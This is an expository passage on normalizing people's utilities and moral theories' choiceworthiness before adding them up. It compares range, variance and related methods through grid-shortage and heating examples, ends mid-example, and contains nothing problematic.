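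Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the first successful axiomatization in this line of work to use Arrow's framework. They weakened Arrow's axioms and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened version. Their main change was to drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops the collective ranking from responding to how intense people's preferences are. Börgers and Choo point out that the theorem also depends on a continuity axiom. Without it, a person's weight could depend on how many others share her preferences.

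Dhillon and Mertens thought they had disproved the idea that a collective ranking needs interpersonal comparisons. Baccelli argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022) that their approach still makes such comparisons, in another way. Rule C lies 15% of the way from worst to best for residents and 90% of the way for businesses. These percentages are the same in any units, so we can compare them without a theory of whose feelings are stronger. But calculating them requires knowing each person's worst and best options, which may not be among the two being ranked. On Baccelli's view, the comparison therefore relies on options that Arrow called irrelevant and that his independence condition forbids using.

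The two groups' preferences establish that 15 is less than 90, but treating these percentages as the right thing to add up is a judgment. That judgment makes the choice of list important.

### Available options and conceivable options

Peitler and Schlag show that "worst" and "best" can refer to two different lists. One is the menu of available options. The other contains every option that could arise in that kind of situation, including those nobody can choose today.

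Normalizing over the menu breaks menu independence, which means that removing an option from the menu can't change how the remaining options rank. Normalizing over all conceivable options breaks Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which, as Peitler and Schlag state it, requires that the ranking of the menu not depend on what people think of options outside it. Arrow combined these two conditions. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy both if its rankings meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, respect the strong Pareto principle and treat people anonymously.

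In both cases a weaker version of the lost condition still holds. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable if each person finds it exactly as good as some gamble over the other options, which can be a different gamble for each person. Rule C is comparable to A and B, since each group is indifferent between C and some gamble over the other two. A comparable option lies between each person's existing extremes, so adding it cannot move anyone's 0 or 1. Under the weaker condition for menus, adding or removing comparable options must not change how the others rank. With n people and at least 2n + 4 possible options, relative utilitarianism over the menu is the only rule that satisfies this condition and the other conditions.

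The grid shows how the proof works. When the menu has only A and B, each rule is best for one group and worst for the other, so a planner who favours neither group must be indifferent between them. Adding C, which is comparable, leaves A and B tied, so the two groups' zero-one scores must have equal weights. With equal weights, C ranks above both.

The claim that A and B are mirror images is the weak point. They are mirror images in everything we can learn about people's preferences from the menu, but that may be very little.

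*Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce 2021) gives an example in which people's rankings contain almost no information about how much is at stake for them. Someone must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. Then a messenger explains that the first four children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. Under x she dies a long and terrifying death. Nobody's ranking has changed, yet almost anyone would now choose y.

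Range normalization over the menu gives the wrong answer here, because each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x wins 4 to 1. With only two options, relative utilitarianism over the menu is the same as majority voting among people who have a preference.

Peitler and Schlag fix the example by adding four options that are conceivable but unavailable. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. The difference of one toy is now a tiny part of those children's scales. Suppose all five children score y at 0.999. Then y totals 4.995, and x still totals 4 because the fifth child scores it 0.

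This is the right answer, but the planner got it by choosing which options to add. If the list also included an option so good for the fifth child that being cured scored only 0.002 for her, y's total would drop to 3.998 and x would win again. Adding the four deaths gives the right answer because the planner already believes that dying is about equally bad for every child.

Pearce draws a different lesson from the story, that the mistake was to think rankings contain everything relevant. Arrow's independence condition can't be what went wrong, because with only two options there are no others to ignore and the condition is trivially satisfied. In a second version of the story, the first four children say that x would be better, they guess, and ask whether they can go back to playing. The fifth says that x would plunge her into a crisis she would probably never get over. An adult in the room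 would understand what that meant without imagining extra options, but a computer that received only the children's rankings would need them.

### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Suppose an engineer adds a rule D to the grid controller's list, perhaps as a worst case for testing. Rule D cuts off every business for a week at a time and does no more for homes than B does. Residents score it 0 and businesses score it −100. Everyone prefers C to D, so D cannot win.

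The residents' scale still runs from 0 to 100, but the businesses' scale now runs from −100 to 100. For the businesses, Rule A, which used to be their worst option, rises from 0 to 0.5, C rises to 0.95, and B stays at 1. Rule A now totals 1.5, against 1.1 for C and 1 for B, so adding an option that nobody wants has changed the winner from C to A.

The businesses lost because the list now includes rule D, which is terrible for them. The gap between A and B used to fill their whole scale and now fills half of it, which halves their weight. A would have won even if businesses had given D a less extreme score of −6.

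Someone on the businesses' side could do the same with a rule E, which residents score −100 and businesses score 0.

| Options on the list | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | C |
| A, B, C, D | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.48 | B |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.53 | C |

Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the weights. An engineer who can add hopeless options can make any of the three rules win without changing anyone's scores, and anyone reading a log of the calculation would see that she treated every group identically. Adding D doesn't violate Peitler and Schlag's condition on menus, because D isn't comparable, as no gamble over A, B and C is as bad for businesses as D.

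According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because adding an option that everyone rejects can change its result. The paper proposes measuring each person's range only over undominated options and gambles. An option or gamble is undominated if no other is better for at least one person and worse for no one. Everyone prefers C to D, so D no longer counts. The businesses' scale again runs from 0 to 100, and C wins.

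This stops the engineer from using D as it stands, but she can revise it to give homes slightly more power than A does, so that residents score it 101. The revised D is now the residents' favourite, so no other rule dominates it, and it stretches the businesses' scale as before. Rule A wins with about 1.49, against 1.10 for C.

Dhillon and Mertens instead assume a list "sufficiently encompassing" to include each person's best and worst options in a universal set, as quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. Adding D then changes nothing, because the list already contains D and much worse outcomes. But somebody still has to decide what the universal set includes. If it includes a blackout that bankrupts half the city's firms but nothing comparably bad for residents, businesses will have less weight in every later decision, and this is settled before anyone has discussed a rule for shortages.

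### Who gains and who loses

People gain from range normalization when they have little at stake compared with others. But we need a measure from outside the zero-one scale to say that someone has little at stake.

Peitler and Schlag give the example of a company that sells a product to students and adults. If it may charge them different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. If it must charge everyone the same, both pay $30. Economists usually add up consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they do pay.

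| | Different prices | Same price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' zero-one score | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' zero-one score | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A single price gives a higher total surplus. On the zero-one scale, 0 means a price so high that nobody in the group buys, and 1 means getting the product at cost, which is zero here. The students' loss from a single price is larger on this scale than the adults' gain, so different prices are better if the two groups are the same size. The students' preference prevails even though they have $7,500 at stake and the adults have $18,750. If students made up less than about 29% of buyers, a single price would be better on this scale too. The formula doesn't take income into account, so it would favour a group of millionaires with a mild interest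 in the product in the same way. Many people would still welcome the result in this case, since students tend to have less money and a dollar may matter more to them.

The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose each person's scale covers everything the city decides, from schools to sewers. Two shop owners barely care about the shortage rule and put A at 0.500 and B at 0.501. A woman who needs a ventilator at home puts A at 0.9 and B at 0.1. On this wide scale, A wins by 1.9 to about 1.1. If the city normalizes over A and B alone, B wins by 2 to 1, because each shop owner's slight preference for B counts as much as the woman's strong preference for A.

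People who claim enormous stakes lose influence under this rule. A business could score the rules at 0, 1,000,000 and 900,000, and the formula would still turn its scores into 0, 1 and 0.9. The philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster would have no more influence than anyone else. Karni and Weymark consider this an advantage. They argue that even if somebody could measure well-being objectively, a rule that followed the measurements might be unattractive because it would respond to people's different capacities for well-being.

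That is a good argument against feeding the monster, who would be fine without the extra resources, but a much weaker one against the woman with the ventilator, whose stakes are high because she could die. The formula has to treat the two alike because it discards the information that would distinguish them.

### Defences that cover more than one scale

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects researchers' reasons for normalizing utilities. The work it surveys comes from computational social choice, which designs and analyses algorithms for voting and for dividing goods. Much of that work uses a scale on which each person's utilities add up to 1, so each reason has to be checked to see whether it also applies to the zero-one scale.

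Some of the reasons for this scale support any normalization. One is that normalizing makes the result independent of the units people report in. Another is that computer scientists find it hard to prove that a method comes reasonably close to the highest possible total if utilities can be arbitrarily large. Aziz calls this second reason "somewhat 'self-serving'", and it has no bearing on who should get power in a shortage. Reading a score as a person's certainty that she would like an option makes sense for choosing a film, but residents are quite certain what they think of rule B.

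Another defence is that what matters is how much of their maximum possible happiness each person gets. This points to a scale that gives everyone's best option a 1. But as Aziz notes, it fits better with maximizing the smallest share than with adding up the shares. On the original grid, both methods choose C, which gives residents 15% of their maximum and every business 90%, while A and B each leave one group with nothing.

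Aziz's own addition to the list is a guarantee about waste. If an option achieves at least 95% of the highest possible total, no other option would make someone better off and nobody worse off after everyone's utility from that other option is cut by 5%. If one did, its total after the cut would be higher than the first option's, so the first option would have less than 95% of the maximum. The guarantee holds however people's utilities are rescaled afterwards. It helps rule out wasteful options, but A, B and C all achieve at least 95% of the maximum on the grid, so it can't help the city choose among them.

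The strategic defence looks strongest for AI systems that collect preferences from people with an interest in the outcome. Aziz points out that without normalization, someone who reports the highest utilities for every item would get all the items. Range normalization stops people from gaining by multiplying their scores.

The rule doesn't stop people from misreporting the scores in between. If residents report 9 for C instead of 15, C's total falls to 0.99, and A and B tie for first. If the city breaks ties by tossing a coin, the lie helps residents, because they prefer a coin toss between A and B to having C for certain. The rule also gives people a reason to play down their fears. With D on the list, businesses can get C instead of A by claiming that D is no worse for them than A. Businesses that admit how much D would hurt them end up with less influence than those that lie about it.

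One defence of this scale is that it is fair because it gives everyone an equal say, as if each person had one vote. The philosopher Ted Lockhart made a similar proposal for weighing rival moral theories. Sen's objection to this defence is that other scales are just as symmetrical. His alternative is to make each person's utilities add up to 1. That also sounds like giving everyone one vote, but on the grid it leads to A instead of C.

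Sen is right that symmetry gives no reason to prefer either scale, but other requirements count against his alternative. Suppose someone lists rule A twice under different names. Under Sen's rule, each resident's fixed total of utility is now divided among options that include two copies of their favourite, so each copy gets a smaller score. The totals become about 0.47 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.54 for C, and A loses because it appears twice. On the zero-one scale, the duplicate changes nothing. Adding an option to that scale can affect a person's weight only if it is worse than their worst or better than their best, whereas under Sen's rule almost any added option can.

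The zero-one scale still has at least one serious rival, the scale that ignores dominated options. That scale is just as symmetrical, and it also ignores a duplicate of A. *Quantifying Inefficiency* derives it from six axioms. Under one of them, removing options must leave the differences between the remaining ones unchanged, provided that each person's best option and worst undominated option are as good as before. If "worst undominated option" is replaced with "worst option", the same kind of proof leads to relative utilitarianism. When rule D is on the list, the two versions of the axiom put different rules first, and a resident or a shop owner would have to read the axiom very closely to see why.

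## Equalising the spread of preferences instead of the extremes

Range normalization sets a person's unit using only her best and worst scores, while the main alternatives use all her scores. Philosophers developed most of these alternatives for moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The book's default advice is to score both options under each moral theory she finds plausible, multiply the scores by her confidence in that theory, and add up the results. The scores measure choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option. This is Harsanyi's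 weighted sum with moral theories in place of people, and it has the same problem, because the unit in which a theory measures choiceworthiness is as arbitrary as the unit in which a person's utility is measured.

Finding something that two theories agree on doesn't always put them on a common scale. Suppose a drug would give anyone who takes it nine more years of life. Utilitarianism adds up the years, while prioritarianism gives more weight to people who have had less, for example by adding up the square roots of their lifespans. On both theories, treating two people of the same age is twice as good as treating one, but if we use one treatment as the common unit, the conversion rate depends on the patient's age. Treating a 16-year-old is worth 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian points and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian point, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. Treating a 64-year-old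 is worth 9 utilitarian points and about 0.54 prioritarian points, so one prioritarian point equals about 17 utilitarian points.

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which applies the zero-one rule to each theory's scores for the available options. He called it a "principle of fair competition among moral theories" and compared it to giving each voter one vote however strongly they feel. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalise the gap between best and worst rather than, say, the gap between best and average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord took seriously both this question and Sen's similar one about people, and proposed three more methods.

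### Six measures of spread

All six methods divide a person's scores by some measure S of how spread out they are:

rescaled score of x = u(x) / S

In the formulas below, m is the average of the person's scores and n is the number of options.

| Method | What S measures | Formula for S |
|---|---|---|
| Range (Lockhart's principle) | Gap between best and worst | max u − min u |
| Max-mean | Gap between best and average | max u − m |
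| Mean-min | Gap between average and worst | m − min u |
| Variance | Standard deviation | √(Σ(u(x) − m)² / n) |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two different options | Σ\|u(x) − u(y)\| / number of pairs |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Average distance from the middle score | Σ\|u(x) − median\| / n |

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so equalising people's variances also equalises their standard deviations. A person with a small S gets a large weight.

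On the grid, the residents' average score is 38.3 and the businesses' is 63.3. Max-mean divides the residents' scores by 61.7 and the businesses' by 36.7. This makes a business's point worth 1.7 times a resident's, and rule B wins. Mean-min divides by 38.3 and 63.3, and rule A wins. When everyone scores the same number of options, mean-min gives the same result as Sen's suggestion to make each person's scores add up to 1. The standard deviations are nearly equal, at 44.0 and 45.0, so variance normalization selects rule C, as the zero-one rule does.

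Equalising range and equalising variance can also lead to different choices. Suppose 21 tenants share a heating system that can run in the morning, afternoon or evening. Eleven of them score the morning 1 and both the afternoon and evening 0. The other ten score the evening 1, the afternoon 0.5 and the morning 0.

| Method | Grid: totals for A, B, C | Winner | Heating: totals for morning, evening, afternoon | Winner |
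|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 | C | 11, 10, 5 | Morning |
| Max-mean | 1.62, 2.73, 2.70 | B | 16.5, 20, 10 | Evening |
| Mean-min | 2.61, 1.58, 1.81 | A | 33, 20, 10 | Morning |
| Variance | 2.27, 2.22, 2.34 | C | 23.3, 24.5, 12.2 | Evening |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.50, 1.50, 1.58 | C | 16.5, 15, 7.5 | Morning |
| Deviation from the median | 3.00, 3.00, 3.15 | C | 33, 30, 15 | Morning |

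(Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because each method has its own unit.)

The ten tenants win under variance normalization because one of their scores lies in the middle. Their standard deviation is 0.41, against 0.47 for the eleven, whose scores are all at the extremes. Each of the ten therefore counts about 15% more than each of the eleven, just enough for the ten to outvote the eleven.

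The last two methods agree with range in both examples, as they always do when there are three options. The gap from best to middle plus the gap from middle to worst equals the range, so both measures are a fixed multiple of it. They can differ from range only when there are at least four options.

### Testing the methods on moral theories

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge the methods by how well they give theories an equal say, meaning that theories in which we have equal confidence should have equal influence on our decisions. Choosing a unit carelessly can badly violate this. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If we match the two theories' units in a world with one person, the stakes in our world of billions will be enormous for the total theory and tiny for the average one, so the total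 theory will settle almost every question about population size. If we match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory will settle almost everything instead. (Whether equal say is also the right aim for people is a separate question.)

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares the methods on four kinds of theory. On a top-heavy theory, most options are near the top and a few are terrible. On a bottom-heavy theory, most options are near the bottom and a few are extremely good. On a bipolar theory, options cluster at two levels, for example because every act either violates someone's rights or doesn't. On an outlier theory, most options are similar, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad.

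Reversing all of a theory's preferences shouldn't change its influence. Mean-min fails this test, as Sen's rule did on the grid, because it favours bottom-heavy theories, and max-mean fails because it favours top-heavy ones. If businesses scored C at 85 instead of 90, the two groups on the grid would be exact mirror images, but max-mean would still make a business's point worth 1.6 times a resident's.

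The other four methods pass, so the choice between range and variance depends on how each treats bipolar and outlier theories. Suppose there are 100 options. A person with a bipolar theory scores half of them 1 and half 0. A person with an outlier theory scores one option 1, one option 0 and the other 98 options 0.5. Range normalization gives their scores the same weight. But if we pick two options at random, the bipolar person has a full-strength preference about half the time, while the outlier person is usually indifferent. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07, so variance normalization compensates by giving the outlier person's scores about seven times the weight.

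Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that range normalization can give bipolar theories absurd amounts of power. In their example, a murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. Range normalization sets the best and worst possible options equal across the two theories, so a lie is as bad for the absolutist as condemning ten billion people to agony is for the utilitarian. If four people are in danger, saving them covers 4 twenty-billionths of the utilitarian scale, while lying covers the whole absolutist scale. After weighting each theory by Sophie's confidence in it, the case against lying is still about 50 million times stronger. She would have to tell the truth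 even if her confidence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

This is a good objection to range normalization over all possible options, but Lockhart's principle uses only the available options. Sophie has two, so under each theory the preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, and lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01.

It is also unclear whether variance normalization lets Sophie lie. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all possible options, so its standard deviation is 0.5. After multiplying by her 1% confidence, the case against lying is worth 0.01 × 1/0.5 = 0.02. If the utilitarian standard deviation is σ lives, the case for lying is worth 0.99 × 4/σ, which is larger only if σ is below 198. σ is surely below 198 for everyday options, but variance squares each option's distance from the mean, which gives rare extremes a lot of influence. If one possible option in a million determined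 the fate of ten billion people, σ would be about ten million lives, and Sophie would again have to tell the truth. Variance normalization reduces the bipolar theory's advantage, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord intended, but whether the reduction is enough to let her lie depends on how common the extreme options are.

### Equal distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that examples can't settle the matter, so they also offer two mathematical arguments. One starts from the fact that someone who scores every option the same has no influence on the result. We could therefore measure a person's influence by how far her scores are from complete indifference.

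To make "how far" precise, treat her scores as a point in space with one dimension for each option. The residents are at (100, 0, 15). The points where someone is indifferent, such as (20, 20, 20) or (50, 50, 50), form a straight line. The squared distance from the residents to the point (a, a, a) is

(100 − a)² + (0 − a)² + (15 − a)²

The distance is smallest when a is the average of the three scores, 38.3. It is then 76.3, the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the average. This equals the standard deviation, 44.0, multiplied by √3. With n options the multiplier is √n, which is the same for everyone who scores the same options. Putting everyone at an equal distance from indifference therefore means giving everyone the same standard deviation.

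The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. There are other ways to measure it, and they lead to other methods.

| How we measure distance | Nearest point of indifference for residents | Distance | Method it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 38.3 for every rule | 76.3 | Variance |
| Total change to all the scores | 15 for every rule | 100 | Deviation from the median |
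| Largest change to any one score | 50 for every rule | 50 | Range |

Infinitely many measures of distance lie between these. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that straight-line distance is the only one that treats all directions in the space alike, but they accept that its appeal is partly a matter of mathematical taste. The axes here are options that someone could choose, while most other directions are mixtures of gains on some options and losses on others, so there is no obvious reason for a measure to treat them all alike. The argument does exclude max-mean and mean-min, but it leaves the zero-one rule as a serious candidate.

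### Equal voting power

The other argument uses voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when we know nothing about how everyone else will vote.

Suppose we add one tenant to the heating decision without knowing what the others want. She changes the result between two options if her preference for the trailing one is larger than the gap between the others' totals. For a single small vote, the chance of this is proportional to the difference between her scores for the two options. Her voting power is the sum of these chances over all pairs of options, so it is proportional to the mean absolute difference between her scores. Equal voting power in this sense therefore supports equalising everyone's mean absolute difference.

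For each of the eleven tenants who want heating in the morning, the differences in utility between pairs of options are 1, 1 and 0. For each of the ten others, they are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets add up to 2, so on the zero-one scale a tenant from either group is equally likely to be decisive.

But deciding whether someone gets a pinprick matters much less than deciding whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think that voting power should take into account how much a voter gains when she is decisive. For each pair of options, they multiply her chance of being decisive by her gain. Both are proportional to the difference between her scores for the two options, so the product is proportional to the difference squared. The squares add up to 2 for one of the eleven and to 1.5 for one of the ten. The average squared difference between options is proportional to the variance,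 so equalising this voting power means equalising variance. The ten get extra weight because they gain less, on average, from being decisive.

This is circular, because we can't compare two voters' gains until we have a common scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord handle the problem by requiring that the same scale be used to measure gains and to make the decision. They prove that variance normalization is then the only method that gives everyone equal power. But the proof shows only that the method is consistent with itself. Someone who thinks that the ten tenants have less at stake can reject the scale for both purposes.

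The proof also assumes that we know almost nothing about other people's preferences, and that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which other options are available. People have an equal say in this sense only before anyone knows what the others want. Once the tenants have given their scores, the ten get their way, and none of the eleven could change the result alone.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that equalising variance is the best method because it is the only one that both arguments support. That is some evidence in its favour, but each argument's support depends on a choice that others could reasonably make differently. One argument requires choosing a kind of distance, and the other a kind of voting power.

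### Duplicates and irrelevant information

Suppose someone lists the evening twice, under two names. The eleven tenants' scores become 1, 0, 0, 0 and the ten tenants' become 0, 1, 1, 0.5. The eleven's standard deviation falls from 0.47 to 0.43, while the ten's rises slightly, to 0.415. Because of the duplicate listing, the morning now wins under variance normalization, by 25.4 to 24.1.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had worked on normalization with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compared five of the methods in an online post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He left out deviation from the median. He found that only the zero-one rule always ignores duplicates. A duplicate can change a person's average score and the spread of her scores around it, which affects the other four methods. In another post, *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, he treats ignoring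 duplicates as an axiom he calls "cloning indifference".

Armstrong was more worried that both variance and mean absolute difference can respond to information that nobody cares about. Suppose the grid controller will face either a winter shortage or a summer one, with equal probability, and has two possible responses to each. Residents care only about the winter response and businesses only about the summer one. Each option is a plan that specifies the response for both seasons. Suppose that in winter the controller also sees whether the forecast is in blue or black ink, each equally likely. New plans become possible, such as favouring residents if the ink is blue but not if it is black. These plans score halfway between the best and worst for residents, so the residents' scores bunch together and their standard deviation falls by 29%. Variance normalization then raises their weight by 41%,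 although the ink makes no difference to anyone. The zero-one rule keeps the weights the same, because each group's best and worst scores haven't changed.

The zero-one rule, which Armstrong called the "dumbest" of the methods, had every desirable property on his list that any of them had. But he thought it might invite extortion, because the worst possible outcome helps to set a person's weight. Max-mean appealed to him most. It measures the difference between choosing a plan at random and choosing the best one, which is the improvement that an agent with a single goal exists to make. However, max-mean treats mirror images differently and reacts to duplicates.

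According to Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt showed that normalizing by variance resists some kinds of lying when nobody knows what the other preferences will be. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that an AI system usually can't go through every possible plan. It could estimate a standard deviation from a random sample of plans, but a sample will probably miss the best and worst plans, which the zero-one rule needs.

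MacAskill and colleagues address the problem of duplicates by giving each option a nonnegative weight, with all the weights adding up to 1 (a probability measure). Suppose the three heating times each start with a weight of 1/3, and someone splits the evening into "evening, starting at 6:00" and "evening, starting at 6:01". The two versions share the evening's 1/3, so the weighted standard deviations stay the same and the evening still wins. The weights also let variance normalization handle some theories that the zero-one rule can't. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no best possible world, because adding another happy person always makes a world better. Its range is therefore infinite, but its variance can be finite if the extreme worlds have small enough weights.

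Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this works for splitting an option but not for adding one. Suppose an engineer makes it possible to heat the building late at night, and every tenant likes this exactly as much as the evening. Because this is a new option, it should have its own weight. The evening and late night together then weigh more than the evening did alone. If all four times have a weight of 1/4, the earlier calculation applies again and the morning wins. Gustafsson thinks adding a duplicate shouldn't affect what we ought to do.

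### Narrow and broad normalization

Like the zero-one rule, all six methods can be applied to the available options alone or to a wider list. Following Sen, philosophers call a normalization narrow if it covers only the available options, as Lockhart's principle does, and broad if it covers everything that could arise.

Narrow normalization leads to cycles. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove this with three theories, and the same numbers work for 100 voters.

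| Voters | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, all six methods amount to a majority vote. B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. A broad scale that always covers all three options avoids this. With the zero-one version of that scale, A totals 45, B 50 and C 55, so C ranks above B and B above A whichever pair is available.

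Broad normalization also allows a decision to matter more under one theory than another. For example, whether to tell a small lie may matter much less to a utilitarian than to a follower of Kant. For these reasons, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the broad version.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, published in the same year, MacAskill, Ord and Bykvist tentatively prefer the narrow method. They argue that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so a narrow method can't get the stakes wrong. They also point out that people can use a narrow method. To use a broad one, Alice would need to know roughly where a restaurant meal ranks among everything that anyone could do. They accept that with a narrow method, removing an option can change which of the others wins. They don't worry that this encourages strategic lying, because theories, unlike people, can't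 lie.

Gustafsson shows that a narrow method can also lead to choices that are worse according to everyone. His example is about someone who expects news that will shift her confidence between two theories, but the same numbers can describe a city with two districts. The north has 60 residents and 40 businesses, and the south has 40 residents and 60 businesses. Each district chooses between the rule its majority prefers and a compromise. The majority scores its preferred rule 5, the minority scores that rule 1, and everyone scores the compromise 4. If each district normalizes separately, everyone's scores become 0 and 1, and the majority wins by 60 to 40. Across the city, 60 residents then get 5 and 40 get 1, so residents average 3.4, and businesses do too. Both groups would have averaged 4 if both districts had chosen the compromise.

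A scale covering both districts avoids this. Measured across the whole city, the two groups' scores are equally spread out, so the groups have equal weights, and the compromise beats the majority's rule by 400 to 340 in each district. This is a strong reason for a city that makes many decisions to use one scale for all of them. But then somebody has to decide which possible decisions the scale covers and how much weight each option gets.

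Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest using the probabilities that the decision-maker, before seeing any evidence, would have given to facing different sets of options. For a group, the same probabilities have to be used for everyone. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what we ought to do now depends on probabilities we held in the past, and agrees with another critic, Marcus Pivato, that the measure is an ad hoc addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, it isn't obvious that there is a principled way to choose a measure. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that broad methods are hard to apply, but reply that they are describing what makes a decision right, not how to make it. That reply doesn't help a designer programming a grid controller, who needs actual numbers.

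On the original grid, variance normalization selects C for any positive weights on A, B and C, because the relative weight of businesses always falls between 0.94 and 1.5, where C wins. But if the list also includes the hopeless rule D and the other three share the remaining weight equally, C wins only while D's weight is below about 0.6%, and at 1% A wins.

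## Whether equal say suits people as well as moral theories

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends variance normalization for "all individuals or theories", but nearly all its examples and arguments are about theories. Applying its conclusion to people takes a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Combining people's preferences has the same form as combining moral theories when you are unsure which is right.
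2. Theories in which we have equal confidence should have equal influence on a decision, so people who count equally should have equal influence too.
3. The variance of a set of scores measures how much influence those scores have.

If all three premises are true, the city should rescale everyone's scores to the same variance before adding them up.

### The same form

The mathematics is the same for people and moral theories, since both problems lead to a weighted sum. A theory's weight is its credence, the degree of belief in it. People usually have equal weights, so a group's share of the total weight depends on its size. Sixty residents out of 100 people have the same weight in the sum as a theory with 60% credence.

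The numbers stand for different things, though. When two moral theories conflict, at least one is false, and a decision against a false theory may do no harm. But the 100 people all exist, and those whose preferences lose have to live with the decision.

Someone who thinks a moral theory makes absurd demands, for example by exaggerating the wrongness of lying, can also lower her confidence in it and so give it less weight. But a planner can't give a resident less weight on the grounds that someone who wants so much is less likely to matter.

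A person weighing moral theories also has a single set of beliefs about the facts, whereas residents and businesses may disagree about how likely a shortage is. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that when people disagree in this way, a collective ranking can't be both coherent and faithful to unanimous preferences. They don't consider this a special problem for variance normalization, because it forces any method that adds up people's expected utilities to use one set of probabilities for everyone.

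### Equal influence

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want moral theories to have an equal say partly to avoid fanaticism. Suppose a woman is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life has the same value on both theories, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 0.000001 × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives, so she shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth.

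Scaling down the stakes of a moral theory makes sense when the theory is almost certainly false. But if one resident in a million would die without electricity, being one in a million doesn't make her death unlikely. The worry about fanaticism is no reason to scale down her stakes, unless we doubt that she is telling the truth.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also consider the objection that we can treat a person unfairly but not a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little effect on the decision. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but agree that it can guide someone who wants to avoid fanatical conclusions or who thinks there is no true comparison to find.

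This objection seems to make equal say suit people better than theories, since fairness is a reason to give everyone the same influence. But it also gives us reason to consider what each person stands to lose.

### Spread as a measure of influence

Equal variance doesn't stop one group from winning every time. Suppose 51 residents disagree with 49 business owners about ten yes-or-no decisions, and everyone cares equally about each one. Everyone has the same variance, but the residents win all ten. A moral theory with 49% credence could lose ten times in a row without anyone being wronged, but the 49 business owners could reasonably complain that they had no influence.

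People can also change their variance by lying. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, people can game any normalization that respects unanimity and doesn't give one person all the power. In the heating example, the eleven tenants who wanted the morning lost under variance normalization. If they pretend to like the afternoon half as much as the morning, everyone has the same variance, and the morning wins with 26.9, against 25.7 for the afternoon and 24.5 for the evening.

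### The monster and the patients

Robert Nozick invented the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. If an apple is worth 1 unit of utility to an ordinary person and 100 to the monster, giving the monster every apple maximizes total utility. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to shrink the monster's scores before adding them to everyone else's.

Derek Parfit, another philosopher, thought that nobody can really imagine a being with a million times the well-being of a very well-off person, which makes our reactions to the monster unreliable. People who need electricity to breathe are much easier to imagine. Suppose five people out of 100 use ventilators at home, and the city is deciding whether to exempt them from power cuts. The exemption would make the cuts slightly longer for the other 95. Suppose also that we somehow know the true stakes on a common scale.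 Each of the 95 would lose 1 unit with the exemption, and each of the five would lose 1,000 without it.

In a variation of this case, five monsters replace the five patients. The monsters want the electricity to light their gardens, and each would lose 1,000 units of pleasure without it.

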